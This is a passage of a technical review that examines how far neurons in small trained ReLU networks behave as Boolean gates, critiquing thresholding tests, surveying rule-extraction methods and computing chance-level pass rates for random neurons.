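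The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) computes AND perfectly, but its bias is negative, so it becomes constant TRUE. It counts toward primHit because it agrees with TRUE on every row, even though the correct label is AND. A dead neuron is also labelled TRUE, as is ReLU(x1 + x2), which counts how many inputs are on and takes three values. In any layer, a ReLU neuron that outputs 0 on the all-zero input becomes TRUE, so primHit is at least the share of such neurons.

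Li and colleagues report that constant TRUE dominates the exact matches in their MLPs. They sensibly warn that high scores may reflect trivial gates, and they use the two-value test as their main measure. However, their threshold would also label genuine AND gates as TRUE, so we can't infer from the number of TRUE labels how many of those neurons are constant.

Li and colleagues' standard recoding of two-valued neurons assigns 1 to outputs *equal* to u(0). It labels the AND neuron as NAND, its negation, so it loses no information. Replacing "at least" with "equal to" would fix the problem for two-valued neurons.

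Because the threshold equals one of the neuron's own outputs, a tiny stray weight can also change the label. ReLU(1 − x1 + 0.01·x2) is labeled NOT x1, as we would hope. If the stray weight is −0.01 instead, the neuron outputs 0.99 at (0,1), just below the threshold of 1, and the label changes to NOR.

In deeper layers, the candidates are themselves binarized neurons, so they are all 1 on the all-zero row. An exact match there requires a gate that outputs 1 at (1,1). This allows AND, OR, XNOR, TRUE, the two copies, and the two gates of the form "A OR NOT B", and excludes the other eight. AND is therefore impossible in the first layer but possible later, while NOR is possible in the first layer but not later. XOR is impossible in both. (If one candidate is constant TRUE, several gates may fit equally well, and the recorded name depends on how the code breaks ties.)

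The errors also carry over from one layer to the next. Suppose the first layer has two neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(1 − h1). On Boolean inputs, h1 is exactly AND, h2 is exactly "x1 AND NOT x2", and the second-layer neuron is exactly NOT h1. But h1 and h2 both become constant TRUE, and any gate with two constant inputs is constant. The second-layer neuron's binarized outputs are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so its best-match accuracy is only 75%.

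### Other thresholds

One alternative is to count any output above zero as true. Another is to set the threshold midway between the neuron's smallest and largest outputs. The table shows the results of each rule for the same six neurons, with outputs listed in order for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).

| Neuron | Outputs | At least the all-zero output | Above zero | At least the midpoint |
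|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | TRUE | AND | AND |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.99) | 0, 0.01, 0.01, 1.01 | TRUE | OR | AND |
| ReLU(0.8·x1 + 0.6·x2) | 0, 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 | TRUE | OR | x1 |
| ReLU(1.5 − x1 − x2) | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | NOR | NAND | NOR |
| ReLU(1 − x1 − 0.01·x2) | 1, 0.99, 0, 0 | NOR | NOT x1 | NOT x1 |
| A dead neuron | 0, 0, 0, 0 | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE |

A threshold of zero separates the rows where a ReLU neuron is active from the rows where it isn't. In the first layer, this is equivalent to replacing the neuron with a step unit that has the same weights and bias, so the result can be any of the fourteen two-input gates that a step unit can compute. The weakness of this threshold is that even a tiny activation counts as true. In the table's second row, a bias that is off by 0.01 turns an AND into an OR.

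A midpoint threshold filters out small leaks, but it depends only on the lowest and highest outputs. If a neuron outputs 0 or 1 on almost every row and 10 on a single row, the midpoint is 5, so 0 and 1 both count as false.

Neither rule accounts for what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output. Suppose the next layer contains a neuron that computes ReLU(h − 1), where h is the output of the neuron in the third row. The new neuron is active only when h is above 1, which happens only at (1,1), so the relevant threshold is 1 and the third-row neuron is an AND. The same four outputs have now produced four labels: TRUE, OR, x1 and AND.

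But the next layer could also contain ReLU(h − 0.5), which is active whenever either input is on, so h acts as an OR for that connection. A neuron in the next layer also usually adds h to several other signals, so the level h must reach to activate it changes from row to row. There may be no single threshold that describes how the network uses h.

In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) use the network's output to choose the threshold. They split a neuron's outputs at the value with the highest information gain, meaning the split that most reduces uncertainty about the network's output. If the network in our example outputs x1 AND x2, its output has 0.81 bits of uncertainty over the four rows. Splitting h just above zero removes 0.12 bits, splitting it between 0.6 and 0.8 removes 0.31, and splitting it between 0.8 and 1.4 removes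 all 0.81. The last split is the best, so h counts as an AND. If the network's output were OR, the best split would be just above zero, and h would count as an OR.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez also choose new thresholds for a neuron's inputs each time they explain a different neuron. The same input neuron can count as true at 0.2 for one neuron above it and at 0.9 for another. This is more realistic than a single threshold, but the rules can no longer be combined into one circuit diagram, because the same input can be true for one neuron and false for another.

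Another option is to allow more than two activation levels. *NeuroRule* (2017) groups each hidden neuron's activations into as few levels as it can without making the network less accurate, then derives rules for when each level occurs. This suits a neuron like ReLU(x1 + x2), which outputs 0, 1 or 2 depending on how many of its binary inputs are 1, but a neuron that needs three levels isn't a Boolean gate.

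### Reading a rule from the weights

All these methods need the neuron's output on each row. A separate line of work, which goes back at least to 1988, reads a logical rule directly from the neuron's weights and bias. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe two such methods, and both start from the assumption that every neuron's output is close to either 0 or 1. Each incoming connection then contributes either its full weight or nothing, and a neuron is on when the total exceeds its bias. (In their notation, the bias is a threshold to exceed rather than a number to add.)

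The first method, SUBSET, is similar to one that Saito and Nakano described in 1988. It searches for sets of inputs that are enough to turn on the neuron regardless of the other inputs' values. Each set becomes one rule, an AND of its members. The number of possible sets doubles with each additional connection, so practical versions must limit the search. With the limits that Towell and Shavlik chose, SUBSET still produced more than 300 rules for each of two networks that classify DNA sequences.

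They noticed that many of these rules repeated a simpler pattern. For example, four rules that each required a different three of the conditions B, C, D and "not E" could be written as the single rule "3 of {B, C, D, not E}". Their second method, MofN, searches for rules of this M-of-N form directly. An M-of-N rule is an AND when M equals N and an OR when M is 1.

Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, give an example of a neuron with seven inputs, A to G, and a bias of 10.9. The weights on A, C and F are about 6, and the other four are about 1.

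1. Group connections with similar weights, and replace each weight with its group's average. Here the averages are 6.1 and 1.1.
2. Remove groups that can't affect whether the neuron is on. The four small weights add up to 4.4. With one large input on, the total is at most 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, which is too low, and with two large inputs on it is already 12.2. The small weights never decide the matter, so they go.
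3. Retrain the biases, with the weights fixed and a steeper activation function that is closer to a step. In this example, the bias stays at 10.9.
4. Write down the rule. The neuron is on when 6.1 times the number of true inputs among A, C and F exceeds 10.9, or more simply, when 2 of {A, C, F} are true.

SUBSET would list the same rule as three separate ANDs: A and C, A and F, C and F. Towell and Shavlik estimate that the computation SUBSET needs grows exponentially with the number of connections per neuron, while the computation MofN needs grows roughly with the cube of that number.

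For a ReLU neuron, this rule would leave out much of the variation in output. If we keep the averaged weights and subtract 10.9 before applying ReLU, the neuron is still active exactly when at least two of the three large inputs are on. But when exactly two are on, its output ranges from 1.3 to 5.7, depending on how many of the small inputs are on. The small inputs can therefore more than quadruple what the neuron passes to the next layer, even though they don't affect whether it is active. Over all 128 rows, the output takes eleven different values.

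Towell and Shavlik tested how often the extracted rules gave the same answer as the network on its training examples. In a task of finding the DNA sequences where genes start being read, MofN's rules agreed with the network on 99% of examples and SUBSET's on 87%. In a second task, finding the boundaries where cells cut out superfluous DNA, MofN's rules agreed on 93% and SUBSET's on 86%. On the examples that the network got wrong, MofN's rules agreed with it only 10% of the time in the first task and 31% in the second.

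These figures are for whole networks, so they don't show that each neuron followed its rule. The networks were also unusual because Towell and Shavlik built them from an existing set of logical rules, so most hidden neurons had a logical meaning before training began. They state that networks with random starting weights violate the method's assumptions. The neurons stayed close enough to their original roles for the rules to work, which is encouraging but gives little reason to expect gates in a network trained from scratch.

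*Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks* (Tsukimoto, 1997) approximates each neuron by a Boolean function and writes it as a logical formula, without needing a starting set of rules. For a neuron with outputs between 0 and 1, the closest Boolean function by squared error is the one obtained by rounding each output at 0.5. Finding this function exactly takes exponential time, so Tsukimoto gives a polynomial-time version of the method. *Extracting rules from trained neural networks* (Tsukimoto, 2000) applies the approach to any network whose activation function is monotone, such as a sigmoid.

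ReLU is monotone too, but its outputs have no fixed upper limit, so the nearest Boolean function depends on their scale. The neuron ReLU(0.8·x1 + 0.6·x2) outputs 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.4, which round at 0.5 to OR. If we halve its weights and double its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, but the neuron now outputs 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, which round to AND. A method like this needs a convention for scaling ReLU outputs to make its labels meaningful.

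The formulas can also get long. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, note that Tsukimoto's method is fast only if we limit how many inputs each AND in the formula may contain, and that it can fail to find a function if the limit is too low. They study step neurons, such as one that is on when 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 0.4·x3 + 0.4·x4 + 0.4·x5 is at least 0.8. Tsukimoto's method describes this neuron as an OR of ten two-input ANDs. Liu and colleagues' algorithm describes it more briefly, as on when at least two of the five inputs are on.

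To test for such rules, they first replace every input that has a negative weight with its negation and adjust the threshold to compensate, which makes all the weights positive. The neuron then computes "at least k of n" exactly when the k smallest weights add up to at least the threshold and the k − 1 largest don't. In the example, the two smallest weights add up to 0.8, which reaches the threshold, and the largest weight is 0.5, which doesn't, so k is 2.

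The test only covers rules that use all the inputs, so one irrelevant input can make it fail. For example, a neuron with weights of 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a threshold of 29 is on exactly when at least three of its first six inputs are on. The seventh input never affects the output, but it makes the test fail, and the algorithm of Liu and colleagues then returns a formula several lines long. MofN's elimination step is designed to remove such inputs.

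Odense and d'Avila Garcez applied M-of-N rules to networks with ReLU and tanh neurons. They order a neuron's n inputs by the size of their weights, then try every M for the first N inputs, so they check about n² rules instead of exponentially many. They score each rule by combining its error rate with a penalty for complexity. In the internal layers of deep image classifiers, they often found no rule that was both simple and accurate, and they conclude that explaining a network's internal logic this way "may be impossible" in general. The final layer was much easier to describe. Rules that used as few as 3 of 128 units were often more than 99% accurate.

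### Compiling a neuron into a decision diagram

A step neuron with binary inputs computes a Boolean function exactly, so we can name the function from the neuron's weights alone. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) convert such neurons into ordered binary decision diagrams, flowcharts that test one input at a time in a fixed order and end in 0 or 1.

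In their example, a neuron is on when 1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C is at least 0.52. The simpler condition A + B − C ≥ 1 gives the same output on all eight rows of the truth table. To build the decision diagram, we test A and then B, and add their values. If the sum is 0, the neuron is off regardless of C, and if it is 2, the neuron is on regardless of C. If the sum is 1, the neuron is on only when C is off. The diagram therefore needs one test of A, two of B (one for each value of A) and one of C. As an M-of-N rule, the function is "at least 2 of {A, B, not C}".

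The diagram stays small because different input combinations can lead to the same running total, after which they share the same tests. With 20 inputs and weights of 1 or −1, there are at most i + 1 different totals after i inputs, so the diagram needs at most 210 tests, compared with 1,048,576 rows in the truth table. For n inputs with integer weights and an integer threshold, the conversion takes O(nW) time, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold.

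Real-valued weights must first be scaled up and truncated to integers, and extra precision makes W larger. The original weights in the example, multiplied by 100, give W = 367, while the simplified version has W = 4. Truncation can also change the function if some row's total is very close to the threshold. Chan and Darwiche's 2003 algorithm works with real weights directly but takes O(n·2^(n/2)) time. Shi and colleagues say that the 2003 algorithm could handle neurons with dozens of inputs, while the integer version can handle hundreds.

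The diagram's size depends on the order in which it tests the inputs, and there are n! possible orders. The method in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (Tang, Hatano and Takimoto, 2023) doesn't require choosing an order in advance. It produces small diagrams when the neuron has a large margin, meaning that no row's total is close to the threshold relative to the size of the weights. However, it takes time exponential in n.

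A diagram also gives a quick way to find two-input gates. Once we merge duplicate tests and delete those that make no difference, each Boolean function has exactly one diagram for a given input order. A neuron computes one of the sixteen two-input gates if and only if its diagram tests at most two different inputs. Following the diagram's paths gives the gate's truth table.

The table below compares the assumptions behind these methods.

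| Method | What it assumes about neurons | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-table matching (Li and colleagues) | Nothing, once there is a threshold | The closest two-input gate |
| SUBSET (Towell and Shavlik) | Outputs near 0 or 1 | A list of ANDs |
| MofN (Towell and Shavlik) | Outputs near 0 or 1, in a network built from rules | M-of-N rules, some with weights |
| Boolean approximation (Tsukimoto) | A monotone activation function | An OR of ANDs |
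| Exact extraction (Liu and colleagues) | Step neurons | "At least k of n" or another formula |
| M-of-N search (Odense and d'Avila Garcez) | Nothing, once there is a split for each neuron | An M-of-N rule with an error rate |
| Decision diagrams (Shi and colleagues) | Step neurons with binary inputs | An exact flowchart |

*NN2Rules* (2022) likewise describes existing neuron-by-neuron methods as assuming a single hidden layer of sigmoid neurons. We can still use methods that need step neurons to find when each neuron in the first layer of a ReLU network is active, because the inputs are binary and each neuron becomes a step unit if we threshold it at zero. In later layers the inputs are real numbers, so the methods would describe a simplified network in which each earlier neuron outputs either zero or one fixed positive value.

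### Checking an extracted rule

Some of these methods use approximations, so it is useful to check whether their rules are true of the network. This is easy for a single neuron with binary inputs and an M-of-N rule. To check "2 of {A, C, F}" against the averaged weights in the earlier example, we look at the two worst cases. The lowest total with two of the three inputs on is 12.2, and the highest with only one on is 10.5. The bias of 10.9 is between them, so the rule holds on all 128 rows.

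The same question is much harder for a whole network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking rules of the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one" is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a counterexample is quick to verify once found, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples efficiently. The result covers M-of-N rules and rules about ranges of individual inputs or weighted sums of inputs. It also holds for networks of step neurons whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1.

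Wurm proves that checking a rule about a ReLU network's output is hard by turning a logical formula into a network whose output reaches 1 exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when the formula can never be true, so a fast way to check rules would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly. The value of a neuron deep in a network is computed by the layers before it, so the same difficulty applies to any rule that describes the neuron in terms of the network's inputs. Networks as small as those of Li and colleagues can still be checked, because a computer can go through the entire truth table.

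Wurm also asks whether a set of rules can completely describe a ReLU network whose inputs are real numbers. If a finite, consistent set of the three kinds of rules above leaves only one possible function, that function must be constant. For any other function, the network's outputs can be shifted slightly within some small region of inputs without breaking a rule. On binary inputs, a finite set of rules can describe any function completely, because each row of the truth table is a rule and together the rows fix the output for every input.

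## How many neurons in trained networks pass

Li and colleagues trained small ReLU networks to complete truth tables and applied both tests to the hidden neurons. About a fifth of the neurons took at most two values. Roughly half matched a named gate exactly after thresholding, but most of those matched constant TRUE.

### The tasks and the networks

Each task is a Boolean function defined by a formula, typically an OR of several ANDs, such as (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3 AND x4). A separate network learns the complete truth table for each task. Training minimizes binary cross-entropy, an error measure that grows as the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. A network solves a task only if its output, thresholded at 0.5, is right on every row. Truth-table accuracy is the share of tasks solved.

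Li and colleagues compared the MLPs with the stochastic Boolean circuit (SBC), the gate-based model their paper proposes, so they sized the MLPs to match it in three ways. "Same shape" gives the MLP the SBC's width and depth on that task, which are the formula's estimated width plus ten and its estimated depth. "Same trainable parameters" picks a width that keeps the MLP's parameter count no higher than the SBC's. "Same total parameters" raises that limit by also counting the SBC's fixed gates as parameters.

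Even the largest of these networks are very small. An MLP with four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 neurons and one output has 369 parameters, which is almost exactly the average parameter count of the same-shape networks.

| | Same shape | Same trainable parameters | Same total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of parameters | 368 | 683 | 1,154 |
| Truth-table accuracy | 98.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
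| Two-valued neurons, first hidden layer | 11.5% | 10.7% | 10.5% |
| Two-valued neurons, average over hidden layers | 20.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |
| Exact gate matches, first hidden layer | 46.3% | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| Exact gate matches, average over hidden layers | 55.2% | 55.9% | 57.0% |
| Best-match accuracy, first hidden layer | 94.5% | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| Best-match accuracy, average over hidden layers | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

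All the figures are averages over five random seeds. The first-layer rates for two-valued neurons come from the test with a tolerance of 0.001, and the averages over hidden layers come from the rounded count. Each percentage has a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points across seeds. However, the average formula length is the same for every seed, which suggests that every seed used the same formulas. The small deviations would then show that the results hold up when training starts from different random weights, but not how much they would change with another set of formulas.

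The SBC solved 97.1% of the tasks, slightly fewer than any of the MLPs. These accuracies measure how well each model fits its training data, because Li and colleagues tested the networks on the same rows they had trained them on. With six inputs, for example, a truth table has 64 rows, and a network with 368 parameters has almost six parameters for each row, so it could get every row right without having learned a rule that would predict a missing one. Li and colleagues also used this accuracy to decide when to stop training, and longer training might have changed the neurons' values.

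### Why the paper gives both 10% and 80%

In the first hidden layer, 10.5% to 11.5% of neurons are two-valued. The average over all hidden layers is 19.5% to 20.9%, which is the basis for the figure in the paper's introduction that roughly 80% of neurons compute no gate. The abstract is misleading because it gives the first-layer rate, about 10%, as the rate for hidden neurons in general.

Each MLP's hidden layers seem to have the same width, so the average pass rate across those layers should equal the share of all its hidden neurons that pass. In a same-shape network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, these rates would mean that about two neurons pass in the first layer and about seven in total.

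The later layers must have higher rates than the first to produce these averages, but Li and colleagues don't report the rates for each layer. If every same-shape network had two hidden layers, the rate in the second would be about 30%. If every one had three, the second and third would average about 26%. These are rough estimates because the depth varied with the formula.

The 80% of neurons are definite failures, but the other 20% have passed only the weakest of the tests and include any dead neurons. So the share of neurons that compute a useful gate could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

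### Exact matches

The gate-matching results look much better for the MLPs. Between 46% and 48% of first-layer neurons agree with some gate on the input bits on every row, and 55% to 57% of neurons across all hidden layers agree with some gate on the layer before. In the first layer of the same-shape networks, 46.3% of neurons match a gate but only 11.5% are two-valued, so most of the matching neurons, at least a third of the layer, must take three or more values.

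In Li and colleagues' plot of the gates that MLP neurons matched, constant TRUE was by far the most common for all three network sizes. Their threshold makes this likely, because it labels even a perfect AND neuron as TRUE.

The average best-match accuracies of 94% to 95% also overstate how closely the other neurons match gates, because they include the exact matches. Without those, first-layer neurons agree with their closest gate on an average of 88% to 90% of rows. Constant FALSE can come close to that level of agreement. With four inputs, for example, a NOR of three of them is true on only two of the 16 rows, so constant FALSE agrees with it on 87.5% of rows.

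Larger networks are slightly more gate-like by the gate-matching score but slightly less so by the two-value test. From the smallest networks to the largest, the share of exact matches rises from 55.2% to 57.0%, while the average share of two-valued neurons falls from 20.9% to 19.5%. These changes are small but larger than the variation between seeds.

### What the paper leaves out

Li and colleagues don't state how many input bits the tasks have, how many tasks there are, or how many of the two-valued neurons are constant. The number of inputs matters because a first-layer ReLU neuron with generic weights passes the two-value test only if it is dead or active on a single row of the truth table. One row is a quarter of the table with two inputs and less than a thousandth with ten, so a pass rate of 11% would be much more surprising with ten inputs.

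Other figures in the paper narrow down the number of inputs. While tuning the SBC on the same benchmark, Li and colleagues recorded a version that got 99.08% of rows right but only 87.21% of complete truth tables. The 0.92% of rows that were wrong all fall in the other 12.79% of tables, so those tables averaged about 7% wrong rows. A table for three inputs has eight rows, so a single mistake is 12.5% of them. At least some of the tasks must therefore have four or more inputs.

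The length of the formulas suggests that there aren't many more inputs. Formulas average 11.8 tokens, counting each appearance of a variable and each operator as one. If every operator other than NOT joins two expressions, a formula in which variables appear v times in total has at least 2v − 1 tokens, so v is at most about 6.4 on average. But formulas can contain macros, and a macro with many inputs would allow more variables. A truth table can also include inputs that the formula never mentions. Four to six inputs seems like a reasonable guess for a typical task.

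If it is right, very few of the passing first-layer neurons compute a nontrivial two-input gate, because that would require weights of exactly zero on the other inputs. Nearly all of them would either be dead or compute the AND of all the inputs, possibly with some inputs negated.

The split of passing neurons between these two kinds is unknown, but training may well favor dead ones. A dead neuron's output stays at zero on every row when its weights change slightly, so the gradient for those weights is zero. In the first layer, where the inputs never change, a neuron that dies during training with plain gradient descent therefore stays dead and counts as a pass.

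Anyone with the trained networks could quickly settle most of this by listing each neuron's outputs. However, the code and data don't seem to be public, and the February 2026 listing of the paper by Li and colleagues has no code attached. Measuring accuracy on held-out rows would take a new experiment, because every network was trained on its complete truth table.

### Bands of activation in networks trained on logic problems

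Three decades earlier, Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues found much more orderly activity in a network trained on logic problems. In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995), they reported that the outputs of the network's hidden neurons fell into distinct bands with gaps between them, and they could say what the inputs in almost every band had in common.

The network used *value units*, neurons with a Gaussian activation function. A value unit's output peaks at a particular value of its sum and falls toward zero on either side, whereas a ReLU neuron's output keeps rising with its sum. The network's task was to identify the type and validity of 576 short arguments that Bechtel and Abrahamsen published in 1991, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". It had 14 binary inputs, ten hidden value units and three outputs.

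Berkeley's *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* describes how the group analyzed the network. After training, they froze the weights, presented all 576 arguments again, and recorded each hidden unit's activation. They plotted the activations as dots along a line, with random vertical shifts to keep the dots from overlapping, and looked for bands. For each band, they searched for input bits that had the same value in every argument in that band, and for pairs of bits that were always equal or always opposite.

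Hidden unit 8 had the simplest interpretation. Each of its three bands contained 192 arguments and corresponded exactly to one of the three logical connectives in the task, which input bits 3 and 4 encode.

| Connective | Bits 3 and 4 | Mean activation | Threshold between the lower two bands | Threshold between the upper two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Or | 0, 1 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| If … then | 1, 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0 |
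| Not both … and | 1, 0 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |

This unit is easy to understand, but it isn't a Boolean gate. It has at least three values, so it would fail the two-value test. The gate it matches also depends on the threshold: it copies bit 3 if the threshold is between the lower two bands and negates bit 4 if the threshold is between the upper two.

Berkeley notes that unit 8 wasn't typical, and that many of the other units were harder to label. Unit 3 also had three bands. One held 456 of the arguments, had a median activation of zero, and showed no common features. In both of the higher bands, the first letter of the first premise reappeared in the conclusion, and its second letter reappeared in the second premise. Unit 3 would compute an AND of these two conditions only if every argument that met both fell into those bands, which the search for common features doesn't test.

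Other value-unit networks had many more bands. In *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, Dawson and Medler (1996) trained a network with four hidden value units to tell edible mushrooms from inedible ones, and it learned to classify all 8,124 descriptions correctly. All four units showed clear bands, but one unit's bands are labeled as far as K, which implies at least eleven. Such a unit can be interpretable even though it is far from two-valued.

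One likely reason for the bands is the shape of the Gaussian function. For example, exp(−z²) turns sums of 2, 3 and 4 into about 0.02, 0.0001 and 0.0000001, which are all close to zero, while a ReLU neuron would leave them as 2, 3 and 4. The Gaussian is also nearly flat at its peak, so sums near 0 all give outputs close to 1.

A value unit can compute XNOR, which no single ReLU neuron can. For example, the unit exp(−(x1 − x2)²) outputs 1 when its inputs match and about 0.37 when they differ, so it passes the strict two-value test.

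Flat regions alone may not be enough to produce bands, though. The logistic function, a common sigmoid, is flat at both ends, yet Dawson and Medler report that the 1995 study didn't find bands to be typical of standard networks with logistic neurons. However, *Empirical Explorations in Training Networks with Discrete Activations* (2018) recounts that researchers noticed long ago that the outputs of trained sigmoid neurons often cluster near their extreme values. Training value units and ReLU neurons on the same logic problems would show how much of the difference comes from the activation function.

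The methods also group activations differently. Li and colleagues round outputs to six decimal places, so activations of 0.81 and 0.82 would count as different values even if they belonged to the same band. For the older method, the software guide *Banding Analysis* tells users to choose the bands by hand, and describes an example plot as having "roughly 5 bands". The 1995 study also recorded activations only for the 576 arguments in its training set, about 3.5% of the 16,384 possible combinations of 14 bits. Activations on the other combinations might have filled the gaps between the bands.

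Researchers also disagreed about what the bands meant. Berkeley took them as evidence that individual activations could act as symbols, because a band of unit 8 stands for a particular connective. But he also found that the network represented valid arguments of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" by a combination of bands across all ten hidden units. *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* calls his conclusion about symbols premature.

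None of these accounts of value units reports how many had exactly two bands, so they can't be compared with the 20%. The rule-extraction studies by Towell and Shavlik and by Odense and d'Avila Garcez don't give a comparable figure either, because they measured how accurately their rules reproduced a network's behavior. The only published figures for how many neurons in trained networks behave like Boolean gates appear to be those of Li and colleagues, which come from very small ReLU networks and a single benchmark.

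## Control measurements on untrained and gate-built networks

A pass rate of 11% in a trained first layer is hard to interpret without controls. It would mean that training had added many gates if untrained networks scored 1%, but none if they scored 12%. Scores from networks known to consist of gates also help in interpreting the rate. Li and colleagues prove a theorem about random neurons and compare their MLPs with a network built from gates, but the theorem gives only a loose bound, and the gate-built network's score follows from its design.

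### Random neurons without a bias

Their Proposition 12 covers a ReLU neuron with zero bias and B ≥ 3 binary inputs, whose weights are drawn independently from one continuous distribution symmetric around zero. Such a neuron fails the two-value test with probability at least 1 − (B + 2)/2^B.

The proof uses only the B rows of the truth table where exactly one input is on. On each of these rows, the neuron outputs that input's weight if the weight is positive, and 0 otherwise. Two positive weights and a negative one therefore give three different outputs, so the neuron fails. The proof doesn't cover neurons with no positive weights (one of the 2^B equally likely sign patterns), exactly one (B patterns), or only positive weights (one pattern), which together make up the fraction (B + 2)/2^B.

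So at most 37.5% of these neurons pass with four inputs, and at most 12.5% with six. The true rates are much lower. Neurons with only positive weights always fail, because the all-zero row produces an output of 0 alongside the other rows' outputs. Most neurons with one positive weight fail too.

Li and colleagues don't calculate the exact rate, but we can get it from the earlier test on a first-layer neuron's weights. A neuron with generic weights passes when its largest possible sum, M, is no larger than its smallest weight in absolute value. With a bias of zero, M is the total of the positive weights. If no weights are positive, M is zero and the neuron is dead. If one is positive, M equals that weight, so the neuron passes only if that weight is the smallest in absolute value. If two or more are positive, M is larger than the smallest absolute weight and the neuron fails.

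The neuron passes exactly when every weight except the one smallest in magnitude is negative. Each of those B − 1 weights is negative with probability 1/2, so the pass rate is 2^(1−B). Half of the passing neurons are dead because the smallest weight is also negative, and the other half are active on one row because it is positive.

The neurons that are active on only one row of the truth table compute real gates. For example, a neuron with weights 0.2, −0.5 and −0.9 outputs 0.2 at (1,0,0) and 0 for every other input, so it computes "x1 AND NOT x2 AND NOT x3". With two inputs, a quarter of random neurons compute "x1 AND NOT x2" or "x2 AND NOT x1" before any training.

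### Adding a bias

A bias can raise or lower the pass rate. If it is negative enough, every neuron is dead and the pass rate is 100%. If it is large and positive, neurons are active on most rows and nearly all fail. By default, PyTorch, a neural network library, draws the bias from the same uniform distribution as the weights. The pass rate in that case is the probability that the sum of the bias and the positive weights is no larger than the smallest absolute weight.

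If a neuron has k positive weights, its bias is low enough to keep it dead with probability 1/(2·(k + 1)!). With two inputs, k is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the neuron is then dead with probability 1/2, 1/4 or 1/12. The expected share of dead neurons is therefore 27.1%.

| Inputs | Limit from Proposition 12 | Pass rate, zero bias | Dead, zero bias | Pass rate, random bias | Dead, random bias |
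|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 50% | 25% | 41.7% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 11.9% | 8.8% |
| 6 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 7.7% | 5.8% |

The trained first layers had pass rates of 10.5% to 11.5%. With a bias of zero, these rates are slightly below chance for four inputs and more than three times chance for six. With a random bias, they are well below chance for four inputs, about equal to chance for five, and above chance for six. Since the number of inputs is unknown, we can't tell whether training made two-valued neurons more common, less common, or neither.

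Many of the passing neurons may not have changed during training, because a first-layer neuron that starts dead ordinarily stays dead. This also holds for RMSProp, the optimizer in Li and colleagues' main runs, which rescales gradients but leaves zero gradients at zero. The shares of dead neurons in the table are therefore minimum pass rates for the trained layer. With five inputs and PyTorch's default initialization, neurons dead from the start would account for 8.8 of the roughly 11 percentage points. With four inputs, the minimum would be 13%, above the measured rate, so either the tasks had more inputs on average or the networks started from different weights.

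This is a good reason to count constant neurons separately, both before and after training.

### Chance rates in deeper layers

Chance rates in deeper layers have no equally simple formula, but they are probably higher. In the first layer, a neuron with a bias of zero has sums w1 and w2 on the rows (1,0) and (0,1). These weights are independent, so the neuron is inactive on both rows with probability 25%.

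Suppose the first layer is very wide and has normally distributed weights. Its outputs are never negative, so they are more alike on the two rows than the inputs were. A random second-layer neuron's sums on the two rows then have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, and the neuron is inactive on both rows about 30% of the time. The more similar a neuron's sums are, the more likely it is to be inactive on every row and so appear dead.

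The trained networks had a pass rate of 11% in the first hidden layer and about 20% averaged over hidden layers. Some or all of that rise could be present before training. Running the two-value test on the same networks before their first training step would be enough to check this, but Li and colleagues don't report doing so.

### A network whose units are gates by design

For the opposite kind of control, Li and colleagues use the stochastic Boolean circuit (SBC), a model that defines a probability distribution over circuits. Sampling a circuit involves a series of random choices. Trainable weights set the probability of each option through the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive probabilities that add up to 1.

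1. Fill each position in the first layer with one of the input bits or its negation. The same bit can appear several times or not at all.
2. For each gate in the next layer, choose two inputs from the layer below. The formula for the second choice makes it less likely that the gate gets the same input twice.
3. Choose one of the sixteen two-input gates and apply it to those inputs. A weight of 7.3 on AND and 0 on the other fifteen, for example, makes AND the choice 99% of the time.
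4. Repeat the second and third steps for each layer, ending with a single output gate.

For any weights, the result is a Boolean circuit with probability 1. The proof goes layer by layer, using the facts that the first layer contains only bits and that every gate turns two bits into one. A second theorem shows that for any Boolean function, some choice of weights makes the model sample a correct circuit with probability as close to 1 as we like. The construction uses a full binary tree of gates, with 63 gates for four inputs. Like the hand-built networks discussed earlier, it shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

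The SBC therefore scores 1 on the two-value test by design, as Li and colleagues point out. An SBC with random weights, or one that had learned the wrong function, would also score 1. The comparison is useful for confirming that the definition accepts circuits, but it isn't evidence about training.

### Which version of the model got 97.1%?

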